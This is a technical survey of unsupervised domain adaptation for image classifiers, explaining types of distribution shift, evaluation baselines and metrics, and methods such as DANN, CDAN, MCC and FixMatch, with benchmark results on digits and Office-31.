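# Do domain adaptation gains on Office-31, digits and VisDA carry over to geographic and subpopulation shifts?

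## The adaptation task, its baseline and the kinds of shift

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) trains classifiers to work on data that differ from their labeled training data. A developer has labeled images from one setting, the source domain, and unlabeled images from another, the target domain. UDA methods train on both sets to classify target images accurately without the developer having to label them.

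In *GeoNet*, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) trained image classifiers on photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from Asia. The classifiers failed on ordinary categories such as running tracks, which had unfamiliar surroundings, and mailboxes, which had an unfamiliar shape. Anyone who wanted to use such a classifier in Asia could gather many unlabeled photographs there, so UDA seems well suited to this shift.

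Most of the evidence that unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) works comes from a few benchmarks in which the domains differ mainly in visual style, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, product pictures and webcam pictures (Office-31), or computer renderings and real images (VisDA). Adaptation beats plain training by wide margins on these benchmarks. Those gains may not hold when the target images come from another continent, when they include varieties of object absent from the source, or when some classes become common and others rare.

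### The task, and why it needs assumptions

Let x be an image and y its label, one of k classes. The source domain is a joint distribution Pₛ(x, y) and the target domain another, Pₜ(x, y). A UDA method receives n labeled pairs from Pₛ and m images from Pₜ(x) without their labels, and it returns a classifier h. Its success is the target error

εₜ(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from Pₜ.

The method has no access to target labels, so it cannot compute or directly minimize the target error. Researchers measure it afterwards on a labeled test set. Since 2006, theorists have tried to bound the target error by the source error plus a measure of the distance between the domains. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) continues this work in a setting where labels may be noisy and the same image can have different labels.

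Any bound of this sort needs assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows why with an example of points on a line. The source points lie at the odd multiples of a tiny step and are all labeled 0, while the target points lie at the even multiples and are all labeled 1. Every interval holds nearly the same share of each set, so by that measure the domains are almost identical. No point belongs to both sets, so no point has conflicting labels. Yet a classifier that fits the source with a single threshold gets nearly every target point wrong.

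A better algorithm would not help. A second target domain could have the same points, all labeled 0. The algorithm's input is the labeled source points and the unlabeled target points, which are the same for both domains, so its output is the same too. Each prediction on a target point is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so the two error rates add up to 1 and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

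The same problem occurs with photographs. Suppose the unlabeled Asian street scenes contain many red pillars, and the American training set contains nothing like them. The pictures alone are not enough to determine whether the pillars are mailboxes or fire hydrants.

Ben-David and colleagues recall from earlier work that it is enough for adaptation that the unlabeled distributions are close and some single classifier of the kind under consideration has low error on both domains. A developer can estimate the first condition from unlabeled images, but the second involves target labels, so in UDA it has to be assumed. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, proves that even under very strong assumptions, the required sample size can grow without limit as the space of possible inputs grows. Whether it does depends on how the two domains are related. The paper also identifies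 settings where unlabeled target data meet most of that requirement, and the labeled source sample need only be its usual size.

### How two domains can differ

A joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x | y) P(y).

The joint distribution P(x, y) can be written as P(x | y) P(y), where P(y) gives the class proportions and P(x | y) describes what images of a class look like. It can also be written as P(y | x) P(x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) explains that the textbook kinds of shift come from holding one factor fixed while the other changes.

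Covariate shift, which uses the second split, means that P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The target contains different images, but any given image would get the same label in either domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a car should still be labeled as a car.

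In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays fixed. Railway stations and monasteries are common in the Asian photographs that Kalluri and colleagues collected, and baseball stadiums are common in the American ones. This would be pure label shift if each class looked the same in both regions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1 percent of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5 percent of patients, because pneumonia has become more common while looking the same on an X-ray.

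Label shift changes P(y | x). If an X-ray pattern is 100 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients, someone with that pattern has about a 9 percent chance of having pneumonia when 0.1 percent of patients are ill, and about an 84 percent chance when 5 percent are ill. A classifier trained at the lower rate will miss cases in January, when the rate is higher, even though it has learned what pneumonia looks like. Lipton and colleagues think label shift is a reasonable model wherever the class produces the observation, as diseases produce symptoms and objects produce images.

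Pure label shift is rare in practice. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, point to the COVID-19 epidemic, when the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment protocols, the ages of the infected and the virus itself. They define relaxed label shift for such cases. The class proportions may change in any way at all, while the images within each class may change only a little:

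max over classes y of D(Pₛ(x | y), Pₜ(x | y)) ≤ ε,

where D is some distance between distributions and ε is small. Garg and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify with finite samples. In practice a researcher takes two domains that already differ in a natural way and then alters the class proportions on purpose.

The images within a class can change for several reasons, and one is that the class is a mixture. Write s for a subclass:

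P(x | y) = Σ P(s | y) P(x | s, y), summed over the subclasses s of y.

Subpopulation shift changes the weights P(s | y). For example, Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, note that brooms make up a larger share of the cleaning equipment in photographs from Africa, Asia and South America than in photographs from North America and Europe. In the extreme case, a weight goes from zero to a positive value. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, ask whether a model that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers will recognize a Dalmatian.

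The Dalmatian also shows how the categories overlap. It is a dog in both domains, so P(y | x) has not changed and the case also counts as covariate shift. But the principled corrections for covariate shift need the source to cover every region where target images fall, and this source has no Dalmatians. Formally, the case is close to the interleaved points on the line, because the labels are consistent but a classifier can fit the data without extending them correctly.

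Context shift and design shift describe changes in what a photograph contains. Kalluri and colleagues divide an image into the object f and its background b, and assume that the two are independent once the class is known. The joint distribution then becomes

P(x, y) = P(b | y) P(f | y) P(y).

A change in P(b | y) is context shift. Prabhu and colleagues found that toothbrushes in the North American and European pictures mostly appear in bathrooms, while elsewhere they appear against varied walls and roofs. A change in P(f | y) is design shift, where the object itself, such as a candle or mailbox, looks different. The independence assumption is a simplification, since objects and rooms go together (an old oil lamp seldom stands in a new office), but the split distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail.

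Researchers do not quite agree on these terms. Prabhu and colleagues formally define subpopulation shift as any change in P(x | y). This would also cover changes in context and design, though their examples concern the mix of subclasses. They also define context as information irrelevant to the task. Kalluri and colleagues disagree for scenes, because the background may help define a kitchen. This matters in practice because a method that suppressed the background might improve classification of toothbrushes but worsen it for kitchens.

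Concept shift, in which P(y | x) itself changes, lies mostly outside UDA. For example, the same piece of furniture may be labeled a chair in one country and a sofa in another. Unlabeled photographs cannot reveal this shift because only the labels differ. Prabhu and colleagues leave it out of their study.

### Source-only baseline, ceiling and relative gain

A target accuracy of 70 percent could be good or poor, depending on how accurate the same network would have been without adaptation and how accurate it could have been if trained with target labels.

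The source-only baseline is the same network trained on the labeled source data alone and tested on the target. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays equal, including the pretrained backbone (the network that turns an image into features) and the augmentation (the random crops and distortions applied to training images). Garg and colleagues train source-only models both with and without augmentation because a method could otherwise get credit for a gain that better augmentation alone would have produced.

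The target-supervised ceiling is the accuracy of that network when it trains on labeled target data. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, reported both reference points and, next to each method, the share of the gap between them that the method had covered. Kalluri and colleagues use the same measure under the name of relative gain:

relative gain = 100 × (method − source-only) / (ceiling − source-only).

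In an invented example, the source-only network reaches 60 percent on the target and the ceiling is 80 percent. Method A reaches 70 percent, which covers 10 of the 20 points between the source-only network and the ceiling, a relative gain of 50 percent. Method B reaches 56 percent, a relative gain of −20 percent, because it does 4 points worse than the network trained without the target images.

Relative gain makes results on easy and hard datasets comparable, but it magnifies noise when the gap between baseline and ceiling is narrow. With a baseline of 60 and a ceiling of 62, one point gained by chance becomes a relative gain of 50 percent. Ganin and Lempitsky call the ceiling an upper bound, assuming that target data are abundant and the shift is considerable, but with few target labels, a method that also learns from a large source set could in principle exceed it. Prabhu and colleagues'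 ceiling is the accuracy of one network trained on 80 percent of the target images and tested on the other 20 percent, while their adaptation methods see all of the target images without labels.

Method B is a case of negative transfer, a term with two meanings. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) define it as an algorithm doing worse with source and target data together than with target data alone. That definition suits problems with some labeled target data. UDA has no labeled target data, so the target-only learner is close to guessing and, as Wang and colleagues note, almost nothing could do worse. UDA researchers such as Kalluri and colleagues therefore use the term for adaptation that does worse than the source-only baseline.

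A developer cannot always predict negative transfer, as another pair of examples from Ben-David and colleagues shows. The two examples have identical training data and differ only in their true target labels. The source covers a line evenly, and the target covers only a short stretch at the line's right-hand end. Source labels are 1 everywhere except in a band of 0s just to the left of that stretch. The classifier may make only one cut, with 1s to the left of it and 0s to the right, and it does best on the source by labelling the whole right-hand end 0. Adapting it by giving more weight to source points that lie where the target lies makes it label the stretch 1 instead. This lowers the target error from 1 to almost 0 if the true target labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to almost 1 if they are 0.

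### Overall and per-class accuracy

Even the word "accuracy" hides a choice. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right. Per-class average accuracy is the accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes with equal weight. With aᵧ for the accuracy on class y,

overall = Σ Pₜ(y) aᵧ, and per-class average = (1/k) Σ aᵧ.

Overall accuracy and mean per-class accuracy are equal when all classes are equally common. Otherwise, adaptation can raise one and lower the other. Suppose the target set has 900 photographs of shops and 100 of monasteries. The source-only network classifies 810 shops and 40 monasteries correctly, and the adapted network classifies 738 and 70. Adaptation therefore lowers overall accuracy from 85% to 80.8% but raises mean per-class accuracy from 65% to 76%.

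| | Shops | Monasteries | Overall | Per-class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 90% | 40% | 85.0% | 65% |
| Adapted | 82% | 70% | 80.8% | 76% |

This is negative transfer by overall accuracy but an improvement of 11 points by per-class average. Overall accuracy matters to someone sorting a stream of photographs as they arrive, while the per-class average matters to someone who needs monasteries recognized.

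The two measures also react differently to label shift. If P(x | y) stays fixed, a given classifier's error rate on each class stays the same, so its per-class average does not change, but its overall accuracy does. Had the thousand photographs been half shops and half monasteries, the source-only network would have scored 65 percent overall with the same weights. Rare classes make the per-class average noisy, because each image in a class with 20 test images accounts for 5 points of that class's accuracy.

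Prabhu and colleagues report accuracy averaged over classes, because their classes are unbalanced. Kalluri and colleagues report top-1 and top-5 accuracy over the test images. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five most likely guesses, so a model can get credit even when it mistakes a train station for a subway station. Because the metrics differ, a small gain in one study and a small loss in the other need not contradict each other.

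### The datasets

Wang and colleagues rate the shift in the older benchmarks as small for digits, moderate for Office-31, and large for Office-Home and VisDA. Kalluri and colleagues observe that the domains in these benchmarks and in DomainNet typically differ in style or appearance. Garg and colleagues add that most UDA benchmarks have little or no shift in class proportions. The newer datasets in the table include kinds of shift that are mostly absent from the older ones.

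| Dataset | Images | Main shift between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST, USPS, SVHN) | Handwritten digits and house numbers cropped from street photographs | Style and background |
| Office-31 | 4,652 pictures of 31 object categories, from Amazon, a webcam and an SLR camera | Camera and setting |
| VisDA | 12 categories, as renderings of 3D models and as crops from real video | Synthetic to real |
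| Office-Home | About 15,500 pictures of 65 categories, as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs | Style |
| DomainNet | Objects in several styles, including clip art, paintings, sketches and photographs | Style |
| BREEDS | ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes | Subpopulation shift, with target subclasses absent from the source |
| Dollar Street | Everyday objects photographed in homes around the world | Geographic: context, subpopulation and label shift |
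| GeoYFCC | Geotagged web photographs from 62 countries | Geographic: context, subpopulation and label shift |
| GeoNet | Web photographs of scenes and objects from the United States and Asia | Geographic: context, design and label shift |

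## How adaptation methods use unlabeled target images

Most UDA methods for images start from the same network and differ in one term of its training loss. A feature extractor F, usually a pretrained backbone, turns an image x into a list of numbers z = F(x). A classifier then turns z into k probabilities p(x), one for each class. Source-only training lowers the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With Lₛ for the average cross-entropy over source images, an adaptation method lowers

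L = Lₛ + λ A,

where A is some quantity that needs no target labels and λ sets its weight. Each training step takes a batch of images from both domains, computes L and changes the network's weights slightly to reduce it. The result is an ordinary classifier.

A low value of A implies a low target error only if the domains meet certain conditions. For geographic and subpopulation shifts, the two most important conditions are that class proportions are the same in both domains and that target images of a class resemble source images of that class.

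### Matching feature statistics: MMD and CORAL

If source and target features had the same distribution, a classifier might work equally well on both. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, measured the difference between the two with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for testing whether two samples come from one distribution. MMD sends each feature vector into a much larger space through a function φ and compares the averages there:

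MMD² = ‖ mean φ(zₛ) − mean φ(zₜ) ‖².

Two very different distributions can have the same plain average. With a suitable φ, however, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. Nobody has to compute φ itself, because a kernel κ(z, z′), a score that is high for similar feature vectors and low for dissimilar ones, gives the same result:

MMD² = mean κ(zₛ, zₛ′) + mean κ(zₜ, zₜ′) − 2 mean κ(zₛ, zₜ).

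The loss combines the average similarity of two source images, of two target images, and of a source image with a target image. If the domains are thoroughly mixed, all three averages are equal and cancel. *Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues, 2016) adds up several kernels of different widths, because the features keep changing during training and no single width suits them throughout. Long and colleagues apply the loss to the last three layers of an eight-layer network, where features are most specialized to the training data.

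CORAL (correlation alignment) compares less. In Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, the loss is

CORAL = ‖Cₛ − Cₜ‖² / (4d²),

where d is the number of features, Cₛ and Cₜ are their covariance matrices, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. An earlier version of CORAL left the network alone and transformed its source features, while Deep CORAL trains the network itself. The loss has a useless solution, in which the network sends every image to a single point and both matrices become zero. The source classification loss prevents this, since no classifier can separate classes that sit on one point.

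*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics and may lose finer structure. CORAL can perform much worse than MMD. When Bousmalis and colleagues adapted from handwritten digits to the same digits blended into color photographs, the source-only network reached 56.6 percent accuracy, the earlier CORAL 57.7 and MMD 76.9. They tuned every method on a small set of labeled target images, which unsupervised domain adaptation does not allow.

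Both losses assume equal class proportions, as a small invented case shows. Suppose a network already separates shops from monasteries perfectly, with every shop at point a and every monastery at point b in both domains. Half the source images are shops, but 90 percent of the target images are. Then

MMD² = 0.16 ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖²,

which is above zero although there is nothing to correct. Training can reduce it by moving some target shops to b, where the classifier will call them monasteries, or by pulling a and b together. CORAL has the same trouble, because the covariance of such a mixture is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of shops. That gives 0.25 for the source and 0.09 for the target. It also has a blind spot: with 10 percent shops in the source and 90 percent in the target, the covariances agree and the CORAL loss is zero.

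The losses also assume that matched features belong to matching classes. MMD would be zero even if the features of target monasteries coincided with those of source shops and vice versa, provided the two classes were equally common. Matching therefore works only if target images of a class start out closer to source images of that class than to those of other classes. Bousmalis and colleagues state a condition of this kind, that their domains differ mainly in noise, resolution, illumination and color, while the types of object and their poses have similar distributions. This describes digits pasted onto photographs fairly well, but mailboxes on two continents poorly.

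### Domain-adversarial training: DANN and CDAN

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) uses a second classifier, trained to tell source features from target features, in place of a fixed formula for the distance between domains. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the technique, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed it at length in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They start from the distance between domains that appears in the theoretical bounds on target error. If the best available domain classifier has error rate e, an estimate of that distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it does no better than chance.

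Let D(z) be the probability, according to the domain classifier, that features z come from the target. Let L_d be its cross-entropy over the source and target images. Training looks for a balance point of

min over F and the class classifier, max over D: Lₛ − λ L_d.

Training adjusts the domain classifier's weights to lower L_d, and the feature extractor's weights to lower Lₛ and raise L_d.

1. The program draws 64 labeled source images and 64 unlabeled target images.
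2. The feature extractor computes z for all 128.
3. The class classifier predicts the classes of the 64 source images, which gives Lₛ. The domain classifier predicts the domain of all 128, which gives L_d.
4. Backpropagation works out, from the last layer to the first, how a change in each weight would alter the losses. The two classifiers' weights move in the direction that lowers their own loss.
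5. Between the domain classifier and the feature extractor sits a gradient reversal layer. It passes features forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. An update that would have made the domains easier to tell apart now makes them harder to tell apart.

The reversal is what lets ordinary training software handle a min-max problem. Ganin and colleagues raise λ gradually, because the domain classifier's signal is noisy at first. With t for the fraction of training completed,

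λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10t)) − 1,

so λ is 0 at the start, about 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. At the end the developer throws the domain classifier away.

DANN raised accuracy from 86.7 to 91.1 percent, against a ceiling of 92.2, when the source was synthetic digits and the target was photographed house numbers (SVHN). It also helped from SVHN to handwritten digits (MNIST), but from MNIST to SVHN it failed to improve on a source-only accuracy of about 25 percent. The network trained on MNIST gave the two domains widely separated features, while the one trained on SVHN mixed them much more from the start. Ganin and colleagues think this probably explains the difference, which would mean that DANN needs some initial overlap.

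DANN also inherits MMD's assumption about class proportions. With equal numbers of source and target images in a batch, the best possible domain classifier outputs

D(z) = Pₜ(z) / (Pₛ(z) + Pₜ(z)).

In the example of shops and monasteries, this is 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.64, where the shops lie. The domain classifier beats chance only because shops are more common in the target, and the reversed gradient pushes target shops away from where they were correctly classified. Garg and colleagues cite proofs and experiments showing that domain-adversarial training can fail this way.

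Adversarial alignment can match source images of one class with target images of another. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) argue in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* that features in a many-class problem form many clusters, and that the corresponding source and target clusters may not be aligned even when the domain classifier cannot tell the domains apart. To address this, their conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN) gives the domain classifier the outer product z ⊗ p(x), a table of each feature in z multiplied by each class probability in p(x). If the network assigns an image a probability of 1 for mailbox, the mailbox column holds z and all other columns hold zeros. The domain classifier can then compare source mailboxes with the target images that the network classifies as mailboxes.

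With 256 features and 31 classes, the table has 7,936 entries. Above 4,096 entries, Long and colleagues replace it with a random projection of fixed size. They also give more weight to images with confident predictions, because conditioning on an uncertain prediction is risky. The method is still in use. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) applies it to quantum data and weights each example by 1 + exp(−H), where H = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the prediction. The weight is 2 for a fully confident prediction and close to 1 for one spread evenly over many classes.

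CDAN depends on its own predictions being mostly right. If the network misclassifies Asian mailboxes as fire hydrants, CDAN will match them with American hydrants. CDAN's conditioning also doesn't remove the assumption that classes occur in the same proportions in both domains. The domain classifier receives the predicted class along with the features, so it can still distinguish the domains by how often each class occurs.

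### Using the classifier's decisions: MCD, MDD and MCC

*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) introduces maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), which uses two classifiers on a shared feature extractor and no domain classifier. Both classifiers first learn the source labels, starting from different random weights. MCD then holds the feature extractor fixed and trains the classifiers to disagree as much as possible on target images while staying accurate on source images. The disagreement is the average over classes of |p₁ − p₂|, and it is greatest for target features that lie far from any source features. Finally, MCD holds the classifiers fixed and trains the feature extractor to reduce the disagreement. The three steps then repeat. This is meant to move target features into the region that source features occupy, but the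 two need not be distributed the same way within it, so the loss does not itself require the source and target to have the same class proportions. MCD assumes that a target image whose features fall within a source class belongs to that class.

*Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced margin disparity discrepancy (MDD), which adds an auxiliary classifier to the main one. Training pushes the auxiliary classifier to agree with the main one on source images and disagree with it on target images, while the feature extractor is trained to prevent this. A factor γ multiplies the source term of the objective, and larger values require agreement by a wider margin. On Office-31, average accuracy was 87.6 percent with γ = 1 and 88.9 percent with γ = 4. Zhang and colleagues show that, with an unrestricted auxiliary classifier and γ above 1, training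 reaches its optimum when source and target features have the same distribution. MDD therefore makes the same assumption about class proportions as DANN.

*Minimum Class Confusion for Versatile Domain Adaptation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces matching with a penalty on target predictions that are split between classes. The paper reports that a network trained only on VisDA's source images mistook more than 25 percent of target cars for trucks. Its method, minimum class confusion (MCC), first softens the predicted probabilities for a batch of target images to offset overconfidence. It then builds a matrix with an entry for each pair of classes by multiplying the two classes' probabilities for each image and summing over the batch, with more weight on images whose predictions are more certain. An image given probabilities of 0.5 for car and 0.5 for truck adds 0.25 to the car–truck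 entry before weighting, while one given 0.99 and 0.01 adds about 0.01. MCC divides each row by its total, and the loss is the sum of the entries for pairs of different classes, divided by the number of classes.

MCC never compares source and target proportions, which makes it less exposed to label shift than DANN. But because it divides row by row, a class absent from the batch has a row made up almost entirely of confusion with other classes, and MCC can lower that confusion only by giving some image a high probability of belonging to the absent class. Jin and colleagues consider the effect of source classes missing from the target negligible. The greater limitation is that a confident mistake adds as little to the loss as a confident correct answer. MCC can therefore resolve uncertain predictions between cars and trucks, but it has almost no effect on a mailbox that the network classifies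 as a hydrant with high confidence.

The evidence for these methods was results like those below, which Zhang and colleagues reported for one backbone, ResNet-50. The MMD row gives results for Long and colleagues' 2015 method.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 76.1 | 46.1 | – |
| MMD | 80.4 | 56.3 | – |
| DANN | 82.2 | 57.6 | – |
| MCD | 86.5 | – | 69.2 |
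| CDAN | 87.7 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| MDD | 88.9 | 68.1 | 74.6 |

A 22-point gain on Office-Home is very large. Some of the methods compared also used techniques such as entropy minimization, so the differences between rows do not come from the adaptation terms alone.

### Self-training: FixMatch and SENTRY

Self-training takes the classes the network predicts for target images, called pseudo-labels, and trains the network on them as if a person had supplied them. Pseudo-labels are often wrong, so self-training methods differ mainly in how they choose which ones to use.

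*FixMatch* (2020) comes from semi-supervised learning, where a few images have labels and many similar ones do not. UDA researchers use it with source images as the labeled set and target images as the unlabeled set. For each unlabeled image u it makes a weakly altered copy α(u), for instance by a flip or a small shift, and a strongly distorted copy 𝒜(u). If the highest class probability on the weak copy reaches a threshold τ, that class becomes the pseudo-label ŷ and the image contributes

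−log p(ŷ | 𝒜(u))

to the loss. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The easy version of the photograph thus supplies a label for the hard version. Without the distortion, the network would merely be raising a probability that was already high. *DoubleMatch* (2022), an extension of FixMatch, describes the strong distortions as crucial to its advantage over earlier methods.

Confidence thresholds can be unreliable on a new domain, where networks are often confidently wrong. *SENTRY* (Prabhu, Khare and colleagues, 2020) criticizes both thresholds and entropy minimization, which pushes every target prediction toward certainty, for this reason. If a shift has moved a whole class to the wrong side of a decision boundary, both methods can reinforce the error.

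SENTRY uses a vote, instead of the network's confidence, to judge whether a prediction is reliable. It makes several randomly distorted copies of a target image and compares the network's prediction on each with its prediction on the original. If most agree, training makes the network more certain about one of the agreeing copies by lowering the entropy of its prediction. If most disagree, training raises the entropy on one of the disagreeing copies. The share of images that pass the vote grows as training goes on. Prabhu and colleagues report improvements over the previous best results on 27 of 31 domain shifts. A wrong prediction can still pass the vote, because the network can give the same wrong answer to every copy.

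In their later geographic study, Prabhu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, selective self-training (SST), which trains on pseudo-labels with at least 90 percent confidence. Both SST and SENTRY use pseudo-labels to draw roughly equal numbers of target images from each class. SENTRY also has a term that rewards spreading predictions over all classes.

FixMatch's loss doesn't require the two domains to have the same class proportions, but the proportions still affect training through the pseudo-labels. The pneumonia classifier that misses cases in January, for example, would train on its own misses. When the target classes are unbalanced, entropy minimization has a further weakness, because a network can reach low entropy by confidently predicting the most common class for every image. SENTRY's spreading term counters this but favors even proportions, so SENTRY also needs the class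 balancing, which in turn depends on reasonably good pseudo-labels. Garg and colleagues found that large changes in class proportions cause failures in all the popular families of methods, including self-training.

Self-training also needs overlap between source and target, though less than matching does. Some target images of each class must be close enough to the source for the network to label them correctly at first, and the others must be similar enough to those images for the correct label to spread. Theories of label propagation state this condition precisely. For example, the network could learn to label Dalmatians as dogs through other target dogs that look partly like the terriers in the source. If it initially assigns Dalmatians to another class with high confidence, self-training will increase that confidence.

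### Batch-norm adaptation

Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract each feature's mean over the training images and divide by its standard deviation. Batch-norm adaptation recomputes these means and standard deviations on unlabeled target images without changing the learned weights. Garg and colleagues credit the method to Li and colleagues (2016) and Schneider and colleagues (2020). They class it as test-time adaptation because it starts from a model already trained on source data.

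Subtracting each feature's average over the target images suits a change in brightness or contrast that shifts the feature by the same amount in every image. The method relies on the assumption that the average moved because of style. If it moved because shops became more common, subtracting the new average removes some of the evidence that an image shows a shop. The method also cannot create features for a variety of object that was missing from the source data.

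### One photograph under DANN and self-training

Suppose a network trained on American photographs is shown a red, pillar-shaped mailbox from Asia and assigns a probability of 0.6 to hydrant and 0.3 to mailbox. The numbers here and below are invented.

Under DANN, the photograph affects training from the first steps, as soon as λ rises above zero. The domain classifier might give it a probability of 0.8 of coming from the target. The reversed gradient then changes the feature extractor so that the pillar's features look more like those of American photographs. If the domain classifier is linear, the gradient pushes the features of every target photograph in the same direction, whatever the photograph shows. With a deeper domain classifier, the direction depends on where the features lie, but still not on the true class. The pillar may end up among American mailboxes or American hydrants,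 and either result satisfies the loss equally well.

Suppose it does reach the mailboxes, and that mailboxes make up 2 percent of the American photographs and 6 percent of the Asian ones. The best domain classifier would then give anything in that region a 0.06 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.75 probability of being Asian. The push would therefore continue, away from the correct class and toward classes that are more common in America.

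Under FixMatch with a threshold of 0.9, the same photograph has no effect at first because its highest class probability, 0.6, is too low. Other Asian mailboxes, which are square and stand on posts, score 0.95, so the network trains on copies of them with distorted colors and crops. As it comes to rely less on color and outline and more on the letter slot, the pillar's probability for mailbox may rise to 0.92. The pillar then receives the correct pseudo-label, and training on it helps the network recognize the next unusual mailbox. But if the network had started at 0.93 for hydrant, the pillar would have entered training immediately with the wrong label. SENTRY would have detected this mistake only if most of the distorted copies had received a different label from the original. In FixMatch, the tripled share of mailboxes does not push the photograph's prediction toward mailbox, and the outcome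 depends on which predictions were right at the start.

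## Ceilings, wrong labels and pretraining overlap in Office-31, digits and VisDA

It helps to know how reliable the gains on digits, Office-31 and VisDA are before asking whether they carry over to other shifts. Adaptation can add little when a source-only network is already near the ceiling, and wrong test labels or a backbone that learned the target classes during pretraining can distort the comparison.

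### Digits

A benchmark for adaptation needs the same classes in every domain. According to *Adaptiope* (Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, 2021), early researchers turned to digits because several datasets with the same ten classes already existed. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits in gray on a clean background, and USPS has another 9,298. SVHN has color crops of house numbers, often blurred or cluttered. Researchers generated two more domains by computer. For MNIST-M, they inverted the colors of a random piece of a photograph wherever an MNIST digit has ink. For the synthetic digits, they used computer fonts in varied colors, sizes and positions.

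Bousmalis and colleagues compared several methods on these data in 2016.

| Task | Source-only | MMD | DANN | Ceiling | Relative gain of DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 56.6 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 98.7 | 49% |
| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 92.4 | 63% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 99.5 | 29% |

DANN gained 11.5 points from SVHN to MNIST, less than a third of the gap to the ceiling. It gained 3.6 points from synthetic digits to SVHN, almost two thirds of the gap. Bousmalis and colleagues consider SVHN to MNIST rather difficult because house numbers vary in blur, clutter and contrast but little in digit shape, while handwriting varies a great deal in shape. The task therefore includes some shift in digit design as well as style. It is only one task, but its relative gain is the lowest of the three.

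The size of the gain also depends on who ran the experiment. Ganin and colleagues had published 54.9 percent for source-only training on this task and 73.8 for DANN, a gain of 18.9 points. Bousmalis and colleagues reran both and got 59.2 and 70.7, a gain of 11.5 points. They also found negative transfer from synthetic digits to SVHN, where the earlier version of CORAL scored 1.5 points below source-only training even though they had tuned it with 1,000 target labels.

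Digits are no longer a demanding test. *VirDA* (2025) trains a small layer to alter the input images and leaves the backbone unchanged. It reports an average of 94.8 percent over three common tasks (SVHN to MNIST, USPS to MNIST and MNIST to USPS), compared with 95.6 for MCD, a method from 2017. These tasks leave out MNIST to SVHN, where DANN had failed. Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, call MNIST outdated for evaluating adaptation because many methods exceed 98 percent.

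### Office-31

Office-31 covers 31 kinds of office object, such as backpacks, staplers and desk lamps. Its Amazon domain has 2,817 product pictures that a program collected from the online store. The DSLR domain has 498 photos taken with a digital SLR camera, and the Webcam domain has 795 taken with a webcam at much lower resolution. Chaddad and colleagues give the total as 4,652, but the domain counts in their paper add up to 4,110, the total that Ringwald and Stiefelhagen give. Each domain can be the source or target for each of the others, which makes six tasks, and papers usually report the average accuracy over all six.

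Ringwald and Stiefelhagen ran four methods with a ResNet-50 backbone. The table shows the most accurate, RSDA-MSTN, which aligns each class's average features across domains and trains on pseudo-labels with a loss designed to limit the effect of wrong ones.

| Task | Source-only | RSDA-MSTN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to DSLR | 81.8 | 94.9 | 13.1 |
| Amazon to Webcam | 75.1 | 94.9 | 19.8 |
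| DSLR to Amazon | 62.6 | 76.5 | 13.9 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 63.9 | 78.3 | 14.4 |
| DSLR to Webcam | 96.3 | 99.1 | 2.8 |
| Webcam to DSLR | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 79.8 | 90.6 | 10.8 |

Without any adaptation, the network trained on webcam pictures gets only four or five of the 498 DSLR pictures wrong. Bousmalis and colleagues found that the 12 DSLR pictures of backpacks show five backpacks, and the 29 webcam pictures show the same five in similar poses. So to transfer between these domains, a network only has to recognize particular objects it has already seen through another camera. *Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings* (2025) leaves out Webcam to DSLR as uninformative and describes this as common practice.

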